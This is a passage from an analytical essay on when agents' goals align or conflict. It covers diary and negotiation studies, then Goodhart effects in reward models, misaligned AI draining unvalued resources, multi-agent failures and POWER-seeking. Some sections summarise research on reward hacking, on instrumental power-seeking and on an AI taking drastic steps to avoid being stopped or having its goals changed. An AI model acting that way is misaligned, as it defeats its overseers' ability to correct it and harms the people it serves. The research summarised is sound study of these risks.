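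The three researchers leave open whether stronger assumptions or a different set-up would give better estimates. One promising set-up uses software agents, because an experimenter can often rerun the same situation and make one agent act differently to show what would have happened. The agents' payoffs are harder to obtain, because developers know what reward they used in training, but a system may have learned to prefer something else.

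### Asking the people involved

People can describe their situation, which raises the question of whether they perceive the features that matter. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *How Do People Think About Interdependence?*, started from a theory that grew out of Kelley and Thibaut's analysis of payoff tables. It describes situations by six features:

- how much each person's results depend on what both do (mutual dependence)
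- who has more control over the results (power)
- how far the two people's interests conflict
- how far they need to coordinate
- whether what happens now affects their later dealings
- how well each knows what the other wants

The researchers wrote 242 statements about these features and used experts' ratings to cut them to 72. In each of the first two studies, about 300 Americans described a recent situation with another person and rated how well each statement described it. If people perceive a feature, those who agree that a situation has a lot of it should disagree that it has little.

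Coordination failed this test. Ratings of the statements for high and low coordination were positively correlated, at 0.24 in one study and 0.34 in the other. The statements also overlapped with those about mutual dependence, and even the experts had trouble classifying them. Gerpott and colleagues dropped coordination and kept the other five features, with six statements for each in the final questionnaire.

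The statements about power had the same fault at first, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.38. The researchers kept power as a feature but replaced the statements with simple questions about which person had more or less control. People may therefore notice more about coordination than the statements about it could measure.

The lack of a separate score for coordination matters in cases like the soup and the cake, where everything depends on whether Ana and Ben come at different times. Kelley and Thibaut call this pure joint control. The questionnaire could show that Ana and Ben depend on each other and that their interests agree, but it would not separately measure their need to schedule their visits.

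### How often people report a conflict of interest

*Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho and colleagues, 2020) reports two diary studies in the Netherlands that used a ten-item version of the questionnaire. For a week, participants received seven messages a day, each linking to a short survey about the latest situation they had been in. In the first study, 139 couples described 6,766 situations with their partners. In the second, 284 individuals described 7,248 situations with anyone from relatives to strangers.

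Participants rated conflict of interest from 1 to 5. Only 7.25% of the situations in the first study and 9.45% in the second scored above the midpoint. Most participants also reported that they and the other person had equal power, and they said their own behaviour left the other person worse off only about 5% of the time.

People reported less cooperation when they perceived more conflict. In the couples study, one partner rated the conflict and the other reported how helpful the first had been. When perceived conflict was one standard deviation higher, reported cooperation was 0.13 standard deviations lower. In the second study, where each participant supplied all the ratings, it was 0.28 lower for the participant's own cooperation and 0.32 lower for the other person's. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the method, because somebody in a bad mood may exaggerate both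 the conflict and the other person's selfishness.

The link was stronger when people depended heavily on each other. The figure for the participant's own cooperation was 0.32 at high mutual dependence and 0.23 at low. Relative power made no difference on its own, although the researchers had expected powerful people to cooperate less.

Both partners in the couples study described the same situation 1,781 times, so their ratings can also be checked against each other. Columbus and colleagues report strong agreement between the partners' overall patterns of answers, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But most situations were much alike, so even two people describing different evenings would have given similar answers. Correcting for this lowered the agreement to 0.33. For conflict of interest alone, the correlation between the partners' ratings was 0.30. Some of the mismatch is noise, since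 each rating rests on only two questions, but one partner's account is still weak evidence of how the other sees the same situation.

In the second study, participants also rated four games with known payoffs before they learned any results. Two of the games are new here. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In the Maximizing Difference game, both do best by cooperating, and the only reason to defect is to finish ahead of the other player. The second column gives Kelley and Thibaut's degree of correspondence for the payoffs used:

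| Game | Correspondence | Perceived conflict (1 to 5) | Participants who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing Difference | 0.80 | 2.12 | 89% |
| Stag hunt | 0.20 | 2.25 | 82% |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 3.20 | 79% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.80 | 3.23 | 56% |

Columbus and colleagues conclude that the ratings track the objective conflict, but the match is only partial. The stag hunt and Chicken have the same correspondence but differ by almost a full point in perceived conflict, while Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma get nearly the same rating despite very different correspondence. They suggest that people respond more to the danger of exploitation than to reasons for distrust. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that both players can have their favourite outcome at once in the two games with low ratings, but not in the other two. One of the two questions about conflict was whether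 "we can both obtain our preferred outcomes". The participants' judgements seem to match the scores based on best outcomes.

The most common situation in daily life got ratings very close to those of the stag hunt. Columbus and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean daily life mostly consists of stag hunts. People in a prisoner's dilemma might report little conflict because they care about the other person, expect cooperation or know they will meet again. Participants also made their diary entries after the event, when a good result could have made the conflict look smaller.

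A partner's cooperation went with a larger rise in trust when perceived conflict was high (0.11) than when it was low (0.04). This is sensible, because a partner who helps without giving anything up could be either devoted or indifferent.

### Negotiators who assume a fixed pie

Negotiation experiments allow a stricter comparison of perceived and actual interests, because the experimenter assigns the payoffs. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators initially expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, so that any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption.

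The assumption that they disagree about everything can lead two agents to miss an issue on which they agree, or a trade that would benefit both. Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to settle the place of work, the salary and the holidays. Both prefer Leeds to London, and choosing Leeds is worth 6 to each. Getting its way on salary is worth 10 to the employer, and getting its way on holidays is worth 4. For the candidate, salary is worth 4 and holidays 10. If they assume that they disagree about everything and meet halfway on each issue, each gets 3 from the place of work and 5 + 2 = 7 from the other two issues, for a total of 10. If they choose Leeds, and the employer gets its way on salary and the candidate on holidays, each gets 6 + 10 = 16.

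An "incompatibility error" is a failure to see that both sides want the same thing, as when negotiators split the week between Leeds and London although both prefer the same city. A "fixed-sum error" is a failure to see that the two sides care most about different issues, as when negotiators miss a trade between salary and holidays. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were unrelated, so a negotiator who is good at finding trades may still overlook a shared preference.

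*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) reports a simulation by Thompson in which pairs negotiated over eight issues. Both sides had exactly the same preference on two of them, yet 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both wanted on at least one of those two. The failure rate per issue was therefore between about 20%, if each of these pairs missed only one, and 39%, if they all missed both. Even negotiators who did agree on the shared favourite often believed that they had beaten the other side, so if interviewed afterwards they would have described a conflict that did not exist.

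Negotiators who judged the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who learned those interests early earned more than those who learned them late. According to Thompson and Hastie, most of the learning happened in the first few minutes. These are correlations, and skilled negotiators might read people well but bargain well for other reasons. But whatever the cause, both sides lose when they want the same thing and settle for something else.

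Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people with compatible interests often settled for outcomes that were worse for both, sometimes even when they knew their interests were compatible. A bad agreement therefore doesn't prove that the parties' goals conflict or that they misread each other.

The negotiators expected far more conflict than the diary participants reported. The diary participants were looking back on ordinary encounters, often with people close to them, whereas the negotiators were predicting what an opponent wanted before the two had talked. Neither result shows how people perceive conflict in general, so an analyst who relies on such reports should find out when and in what setting people gave them.

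### How much the answers depend on the question

The fixed-pie assumption doesn't seem to be an artifact of one way of questioning negotiators. Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found it in negotiators' numerical estimates, their rating-scale answers and what they said while thinking aloud.

Other judgements shift easily. Bazerman describes a 1990 study by the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, who asked people how an arms reduction proposal would affect the United States and the Soviet Union. Some heard that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and others were led to think that it came from the American president, Ronald Reagan:

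| Supposed source | Favours the Soviet Union | Favours both equally | Favours the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Reagan | 27% | 45% | 27% |

Governments rarely propose terms that would harm themselves, so a proposal is evidence that its terms suit the side that made it. Some suspicion of an opponent's proposal is therefore reasonable. But the proposal is evidence that the terms harm the other side only if the two sides' interests are opposed, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

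People without a stake in the result may judge better. In an experiment in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers noticed compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. Being more involved made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who sided with one party less accurate. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that judgements of the other side's interests were also more accurate when at least one side was a team. However, teams of friends judged less accurately than teams whose members were not friends, and reached fewer agreements that made good use of both sides' interests.

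## What hard optimisation does to the relation

The people in these studies mostly chose among a few familiar options. An agent that becomes richer, faster or better informed can search many more, and its favourite among a million options may be very different from its favourite among ten. Hard optimisation means choosing the option that ranks highest under one utility function from a very large or extreme set. B may gain from A's success in ordinary conditions but lose when A optimises hard.

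### When both utilities follow a bell curve

The simplest case is reassuring. Suppose that each agent's utilities for the available options follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between A's and B's utilities is 0.9. B's utility for any option is then

0.9 × A's utility + a remainder

The remainder is independent of A's utility, averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.44. A ignores it when choosing, so it still averages 0 for the option A picks. B can therefore expect 0.9 times the utility A gets.

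How much A gets depends on the number of options. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for the expected best of any number of draws from a bell curve, which produces the second column here:

| Number of options | A's utility from its best option | B's utility from that option | Chance that it is also B's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | about 37% |
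| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | about 20% |

B gains more when A has more options, but B also falls further short of what it would have got by choosing for itself. With a thousand options, B gets 2.92 from A's choice and would have got 3.24 from its own, a shortfall of 0.32. About two of the thousand are worth more than 2.92 to B. With a million options, B gets 4.38 and would have got 4.86, a shortfall of almost 0.5, and about six options are worth more than 4.38 to B.

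All these figures grow slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the average value of the best of ten billion options at only 6.45, and B would get 5.80 of that.

When payoffs follow bell curves, the sign of their correlation determines whether A's success helps or harms B, however many options A has. If A picks its best option out of a thousand, B on average gains 0.32 at a correlation of 0.1, neither gains nor loses at 0, and loses 2.92 at −0.9. The sign of the effect on B changes only if one of the assumptions fails.

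### Why the two agents' favourites rarely coincide

The last column of the table falls towards zero because of a result that Sibuya (1960) proved in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. If the options' values to A and B follow bell curves with any correlation below 1, the share of A's top options that are also among B's shrinks to zero as "top" narrows from the best 1% for each agent to the best 0.1% and beyond. *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (Balkema and Nolde, 2009) explains that the chance that one option is best for both agents shrinks to zero exactly when this share does.

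Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give the chance for any number of options n:

n × the average of F^(n − 1)

F is the probability that a random option is worse for both agents than a given option. Any of the n options could be the shared favourite, and an option is the shared favourite if the other n − 1 are all worse for both agents. If the two goals are unrelated, the formula gives 1/n, or 0.1% for a thousand options. The chance of a shared favourite depends only on how each agent ranks the options, so changing the units of their utilities doesn't affect it.

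*Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains the result by plotting every option as a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. When the two are correlated, the points fill a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner, so its rightmost point, which is best for A, is a little below its highest point, which is best for B. With few options, the area near these two points is mostly empty, and a single option is often best for both agents. As more options fill the ellipse, A's best option and B's best option become different.

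For strongly correlated goals this happens very gradually, and the figure is still 20% for a million options. Lysenko, Roy and Waeber also found slow convergence when they simulated a skewed relative of the bell curve. The limit is therefore a poor guide to what happens with any given large number of options. It is also not evidence of conflict, because in the bell-curve case B keeps gaining as the two favourites diverge.

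Other distributions can behave differently. Balkema and Nolde compare yearly high-water levels at IJmuiden in the Netherlands, Harwich in England and New Orleans. The same North Sea storms raise the water at IJmuiden and Harwich, so one would expect their record years to overlap, while New Orleans has its own storms. Two agents can likewise keep sharing a favourite, however many options there are, if what makes the extreme options extreme matters to both.

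### Shared dislikes and opposed favourites

A high correlation can come entirely from outcomes that both agents want to avoid. Two partners own a firm, and each would like to buy the other out cheaply:

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The firm goes bankrupt | −100 | −100 |
| B buys A out | −10 | 10 |
| They carry on as before | 0 | 0 |
| A buys B out | 10 | −10 |

The correlation over the four outcomes is 0.95, but without the bankruptcy it is −1. An analyst who included all four outcomes would conclude that the partners want nearly the same thing, which is true while the firm is in danger of failing.

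Suppose A chooses from a random selection of these four outcomes. If the selection contains one outcome, A has no choice, and B gets −25 on average. With two, A can always avoid bankruptcy, and B's average rises to −3.3. With three, A can usually get its favourite outcome, buying B out, and B's average falls to −7.5. With all four, A always buys B out, and B gets −10. B therefore gains a lot when A has two outcomes to choose from instead of one, but loses part of that gain as A's options increase further.

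When A has every option, B is still better off than with a random outcome, but 10 worse off than if things had carried on as before. An analyst who expects A to become more powerful should therefore compare the outcomes A would then choose with what B has now.

### Differences that dominate at the extreme

Two agents' goals can also separate without any conflict between them. Write A's utility for an option as

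B's utility + a difference

The difference covers whatever A cares about and B does not. When A chooses an option with a very high total, the total may come mainly from B's utility, mainly from the difference, or from both, depending on how common extreme values are in each.

Suppose B's utility follows a bell curve and the difference is unrelated to it. In one version the difference follows a bell curve as well. In the other it is "heavy-tailed", which means that the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, let the chance that the difference exceeds x be 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. It exceeds 20 once in 8,000 options, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 practically never reaches 20. If A accepts only options worth at least a certain amount to A, B gets on average:

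| A's minimum | B's utility, bell-curve difference | B's utility, heavy-tailed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With two bell curves, the most likely way to reach a total of 20 is to get about 10 from each part, so B does well when A does. If the difference is heavy-tailed, the total most likely comes from a single huge value of the difference, and A doesn't need an option that is good for B. This change can't be predicted from the correlation, which is 0.71 with the bell curves and slightly higher, 0.76, with the heavy tail.

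Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They studied language models trained to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. The reward model's score corresponds to A's utility, the true quality of the answer to B's, and the reward model's error to the difference between them. If the error is independent of true quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and true quality has much lighter tails, raising the minimum score eventually leaves quality no better than without any selection. If the error has light enough tails and true quality has no upper limit, quality rises without limit. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

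Developers usually penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, the model can still get a high reward without its answers improving on average. Suppose a model behaves as before 199 times out of 200 and otherwise gives an answer that scores 1,000. Its average score rises by about 5. If such answers score higher and the model gives them proportionally less often, the rise stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

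Light tails protect B only if the difference is independent of B's utility. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the difference and B's utility both have light tails, but the difference varies only among options worth between −1 and 1 to B. A's highest-scoring options all come from that range, because a large difference is easier to find than a very high value of B's utility. Kwa and colleagues give B's utility in the limit as 0, but it is actually 1, since A still benefits from choosing the options in that range that B values most. Either way, B's gains stop, as they argue.

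Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Two models each scored 30,000 random strings of text, and one of them also scored 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. When the researchers searched directly for text with extreme scores, they found only modest ones. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers searched only a tiny part of the possible text.

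Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that optimising a reward model too hard makes true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because errors and quality are not independent, and text that exploits the reward model's mistakes tends to have features people dislike. That would be worse for B than a heavy-tailed but independent difference, which only leaves B with an average option.

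### Draining what A does not value

A limited budget creates this kind of dependence, because A can get more of what it wants by taking resources from things that only B values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose goal leaves out at least one of them.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers value the sum of all four, but the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a sum of 16. As the system shifts attention towards its own two attributes, the designers benefit at first,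 and the sum reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with its own two attributes at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, and the sum falls to 14.1.

The general result rests on these assumptions:

- B's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up a shared budget, so raising one from the limit means lowering another.
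- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- A's utility is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and ignores at least one that B values.
- A continues until its utility is as high as the budget allows, or keeps rising without limit if there is no highest value.

One theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute that A ignores ends at its lowest possible value. If any of them were higher, A could lower it and use the freed resources for something it wants. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may still be quite good.

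A second theorem gives two conditions under which A's optimisation eventually takes B's utility to any given level, however low, or below it. The floor of an attribute that A's goal ignores must be low enough for that level, and the possible outcomes above any given level of utility for B must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or terrible for B. This condition is also necessary, because without it there is at least one incomplete goal that A could pursue forever without keeping B's utility down.

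A town with two funds shows how much depends on the floor. The funds hold 4 million in total, and either can go into debt as long as the other holds the money. The town's utility is −2^(−r) − 2^(−h), where r is the road fund and h is the hospital fund, both in millions. Additional money always helps, but it helps much more when a fund is low. The roads department, A, cares only about the road fund and keeps moving money into it:

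| Road fund | Hospital fund | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

The department helps the town until the two funds are equal, and every transfer after that harms it. If the hospital can't borrow, the transfers stop when its fund reaches zero, and the town finishes where it started. If the hospital can borrow 6 million, the town ends at −64. A bank that raised the hospital's credit limit would leave the town worse off, even though it had given the town another option.

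The turning point depends on a ratio that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "sensitivity", which is how much B's utility rises for each small increase in the budget A spends on an attribute. At the start, the town is 16 times as sensitive to the road fund as to the hospital fund. It is equally sensitive to both when the funds are equal, and by the time the road fund reaches 6 million, it is 256 times as sensitive to the hospital fund. An analyst who can estimate these sensitivities can therefore tell whether A's next step will help B, even without knowing B's whole utility function.

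The theorem describes where A ends up after unlimited optimisation but does not estimate when the harm begins. It also does not apply if A cares even slightly about every attribute, or if A at some point has enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first requires A to leave the ignored attributes exactly as they are. If A otherwise values what B values, any gain for A is then also a gain for B. In the town this rule would be safe but useless, because the budget is already spent and the department couldn't raise the road fund. The second remedy is for B to revise A's goal regularly so that it covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities. If A wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, each step helps B. Combining the remedies leads to B's best outcome. At every step, B lets A trade only between the most and the least sensitive attributes, valuing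 them as B does. But B has to know its own sensitivities and keep the power to change A's goal, and that power becomes harder to guarantee as A grows stronger.

### What happens at the Pareto frontier

Hard optimisation also changes the relation when both agents have a say. Both can keep gaining until they reach the Pareto frontier, where any further change that helps one harms the other, unless the outcome is already best for both.

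To see how the change comes about, suppose Ana and Ben live 1 km apart and have to agree where to put a bench. Each one's utility is minus the square of the distance in kilometres from home to the bench. The bench starts 10 km from the midpoint between their houses, at a right angle to the line that joins them, and moves towards the midpoint:

| Distance from the midpoint | Utility for each | Agreement about the next step |
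|---|---|---|
| 10 km | −100.25 | 0.995 |
| 1 km | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 km | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 km | −0.25 | −1 |

The last column is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which Ana and Ben want to move the bench. It is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. Their agreement drops from almost complete to none as the bench nears the midpoint, even though their utility functions never change. An analyst who measured the cosine only while the bench was far away would badly misjudge how much they agree near the midpoint.

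The same must happen whenever outcomes vary smoothly. Let a be A's gradient, an arrow that points in the direction in which A's utility rises fastest and whose length |a| is the rate of increase. Let b be B's gradient. A small step d changes A's utility by about a · d, the length of the step times |a| times the cosine of the angle between them. Now take a step in the combined direction

d = a/|a| + b/|b|

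If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the changes are proportional to

|a| × (1 + cos θ) for A, and |b| × (1 + cos θ) for B

Both are positive unless cos θ = −1. So if the gradients don't point in exactly opposite directions, some small step helps both agents, and the outcome isn't on the frontier. On the frontier, either the gradients are opposed, with a = −k × b for some positive k, or one of them is zero because that agent has nothing to gain from any small step.

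*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) restates the condition in a form that extends to any number of agents: some set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero. In an example from *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026), which concerns training one system on several goals, one goal is best met when a number is 0 and the other when it is 1. At ½ the gradients are ½ and −½, so equal weights cancel them. Some training methods can stop there, although neither goal has reached its best value.

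The argument applies only to the interior of the set of possible outcomes. If a river keeps the bench at least 2 km from both houses, Ana and Ben may both want to move it closer but be unable to. They then have to disagree only about which way to move it along the river.

Opposed gradients also don't prove that an outcome is on the frontier. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states that they are proof if all the functions are convex, which for utilities to be maximised means that each has a single peak. Otherwise, a large change may help both agents even when no small one would. Two friends may be arguing over the seats in a poor café, for example, when both would be happier in a much better one across town.

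We also cannot infer the size of the conflict from its direction. Moving the bench from the midpoint to Ana's front door leaves Ben 0.75 worse off. But if Ana had moved it there from its starting place 10 km away, Ben would have gained 99.25. So two agents can be completely opposed about the next step when they already have nearly everything that either could have gained.

### When several agents optimise at once

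In all these cases, one agent optimises or two agents jointly change one outcome. Other failures appear only when several agents optimise separately. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as one in which an agent that could do well ends up harming its own result because of what other agents do. He describes five kinds.

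In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system past a point that none would have reached alone. Suppose three fishing fleets share the proceeds, so each wants the total catch to be as large as possible. Up to 100 tonnes, each fleet's payoff equals the total catch. Above 100 tonnes, the fish population collapses and each fleet's payoff is minus the total catch. If each fleet lands 40 tonnes, any two land a safe 80, but all three land 120 and get −120 each. Their goals are identical, and testing any pair would not reveal the problem. Manheim's model has the same structure, and he notes that real overfishing is usually worse because the fleets are also selfish.

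Even two simple agents can produce a runaway process. Manheim cites a pair of automated sellers on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than the other, which always charges 30% more than the first. Each round raises both prices by about 29%, so a book that starts at $50 passes $20 million after 52 rounds. Each rule might look sensible to its owner as long as the other seller's price doesn't change.

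Coordination failure is Manheim's term for a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Suppose two research groups want exactly the same discoveries, and each bids part of a budget of 10 for a share of a laboratory's time. They split the time equally whether both bid 1 or both bid 6, but each has 9 left for research in the first case and only 4 in the second. By competing for a fixed amount of time, the groups use up money that could have benefited both.

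The remaining three kinds involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent exploits its knowledge of how another agent optimises. Manheim's example is an electricity market that sets prices by a known rule. An owner of power lines or plants can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds an agent false evidence or hides true evidence from it. For example, some traders place orders they intend to cancel, to induce others to buy or sell. In goal co-option, the opponent takes control of the system an agent runs on and changes the agent's goal or output.

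These cases show that a stronger A isn't always a better partner for B, even when B shares its goals. If an opponent can predict A's responses, it can turn A's efforts against both A and B. Manheim's models show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In 2019 he described the failures seen by then as minimally disruptive, and expected them to get worse as people deployed more capable systems that interact.

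### When the relation stays benign

Many goals are satiable, meaning that beyond some point, more makes no difference to the agent. If the roads department wants only 2 million, it stops where the town is best off. This makes satiable goals safer than unlimited ones, but only if the agent is satisfied before the harm begins. A department that wants 10 million also has a satiable goal, but it takes the town to −64 by the time it stops.

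*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses the same distinction for future AI systems more capable than people. A closed-ended goal, such as having fun tonight, is limited in time and space, while an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, is not. The paper responds to Sharadin's argument that extreme amounts of power or resources don't generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts, because gaining power takes effort and more specialised means often work better.

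They reply that extreme resources would help with many open-ended goals, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They add that an agent with enough capacity could pursue both the specialised means and power. Even a slight reduction in the chance that somebody will stop it or change its goals could be worth having. The same reasoning applies to satiable goals. An agent that wants only to have fun tonight could still take drastic steps to be more certain of it, if those steps were easy. The disagreement is mainly about whether they would be easy, which depends on how much stronger the agent is than everyone else.

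Diminishing returns help when A would rather avoid further effort. Suppose the roads department values its fund at −2^(−r), and the effort of moving each million lowers its utility by 0.1. The first three transfers are worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the department, but the fourth would be worth only 0.0625, so it stops after three. This leaves the town at −0.63, up from −1.06. If the effort didn't matter to the department, diminishing returns would make no difference, because it would still prefer a small gain to none and would drain the hospital fund.

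Diminishing returns can also change how an agent treats two goals that it partly shares. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards it for each turn it spends on a square to the left, and the other for each turn on a square to the right. Suppose it has 100 turns and assigns a 51% probability to the first reward function and 49% to the second. If returns are constant, spending every turn on the left has an expected value of 51 and splitting the turns evenly has an expected value of 50, so the robot never goes right. If the value of the turns spent on a square is the square root of their number, the robot does best with about 52 turns on the left and 48 on the right.

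The arithmetic is the same if the two reward functions belong to Ana and Ben and the robot gives their wishes weights of 51% and 49%. Because of this tiny difference in weight, Ben loses everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Armstrong concludes that some apparent failures of optimisation are the right choice given what the agent has been told. He thinks people who fear such results often know something about the goals that they haven't told the agent.

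Optimising one goal can also serve another without diminishing returns. *All I know is Goodhart* considers a function that doubles the number of pieces of metal an agent makes, then subtracts the number of true nails. Every nail is a piece of metal, so an agent that maximises pieces and makes a million raises this function by at least a million, however many are nails. People worry about hard optimisation because they expect the neglected goal to resemble "true nails", which an agent can easily fail to make while making pieces of metal.

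Limits on the options or on A's utility can also prevent the worst results. The overdraft ban protected the town, and Kwa and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But a bound can distort the goal. In their example, developers cap an automated trader's rewards for gains and losses. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, but beyond the cap the trader's reward would be the same whether it lost a million or a billion.

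Growth in shared resources can also keep a relation friendly. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* predicts that AI will greatly expand resources and argues that this prospect can weaken the incentive to fight, even though dividing any given amount is zero-sum. Suppose two states share 100 units equally, and cooperation would raise the total to 10,000. If each state values every tenfold increase in its share at 1, going from 50 to 5,000 is worth 2. Seizing 90% of the total instead of half is worth only 0.26, whether the total is 100 or 10,000. A state that risks the cooperation to seize more could therefore lose far more than it could gain.

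The argument depends on those diminishing returns. If a state valued each unit equally, seizing 90% would be worth 40 units when the total is 100 and 4,000 when it is 10,000, so growth would give it more to gain from fighting.

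## How the environment can set unrelated goals against each other

Growth in a shared resource can keep agents from coming into conflict, while a shortage can set them against each other even if their goals are unrelated. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five AI agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on a single server. Each requests the computing power that best serves its own users, and none has a stake in the others' work. Suppose each requests 25 units, for a total of 125. If the server can supply 150, the agents don't affect each other. If it can supply only 100, the requests exceed its capacity by 25, and each agent's request worsens the service the others can give, even though their goals haven't changed.

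An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else. The five agents' final goals are unrelated, but all five need computing power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same means useful, such as money, information and staying in operation. If this claim is true and those means are limited, agents with unrelated final goals can come into conflict.

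### Measuring how useful a position is

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a position is by the agent's average ability to achieve randomly drawn goals. They call this measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. The agent moves between states, each of which gives it a reward. To calculate POWER, we draw a random reward for every state, work out how well the agent could do from its starting point, and average over many draws.

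Suppose the rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10. In general, POWER is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of (the best total reward from the state − the reward in the state itself)

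As before, a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The formula leaves out the starting state's reward because the agent did nothing to get it. The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into an average per step. If an agent gets reward r at every future step, the total is r × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

An agent's POWER depends on how easily it can reach its options as well as how many it has. For example, when γ = 0.5, an agent with no choice has a POWER of 0.5, and one with a free choice has 0.67. An agent that can stay where it is or step to a second state that it must leave at once has 0.61.

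POWER also depends on which goals can be drawn. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the switched-off state would have the most POWER. This matters in the dispute over what POWER can predict.

### Two agents on a small grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents that share a map, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. Their first map was a grid of 3 × 3 cells. Either agent can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The procedure was:

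1. Draw a reward function for each agent, giving a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state.
2. Let the human agent learn the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moves at random.
3. Freeze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it.
4. Calculate how well each agent then does from each of the 81 joint states.
5. Repeat with many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

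The order of learning represents the situation of a person who has adapted to a world without advanced AI and then meets a system that learns far faster.

When the two agents always had the same rewards, they also had the same POWER in every joint state. The human agent benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER was 0.921 when it stood in a corner and the AI stood in the centre, and 0.914 when they swapped places.

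When the rewards were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER over the 81 states was about −0.5. The human agent now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI also had more POWER in the centre, but its POWER barely depended on the human's position, because it could exploit the human's frozen policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The AI's freedom therefore harmed the human much more than the human's freedom harmed the AI, which the correlation alone would not show.

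Neither agent could push or block the other, and they could even stand in the same cell. Their goals conflicted because, as Harris notes, each agent's reward depended on both positions, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's moves would not have affected the human, and the correlation would have been zero. The goals in this experiment are unrelated in the sense that knowing one agent's rewards doesn't help predict the other's. But unlike two people at a large lake, each agent is still affected by where the other goes.

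Harris and Suo then tested how correlated the agents' rewards had to be for the POWER correlation to rise to zero. They gave both agents the same reward function with probability p and unrelated ones otherwise, which makes the correlation between their rewards equal to p. The POWER correlation reached zero when p was about 0.2.

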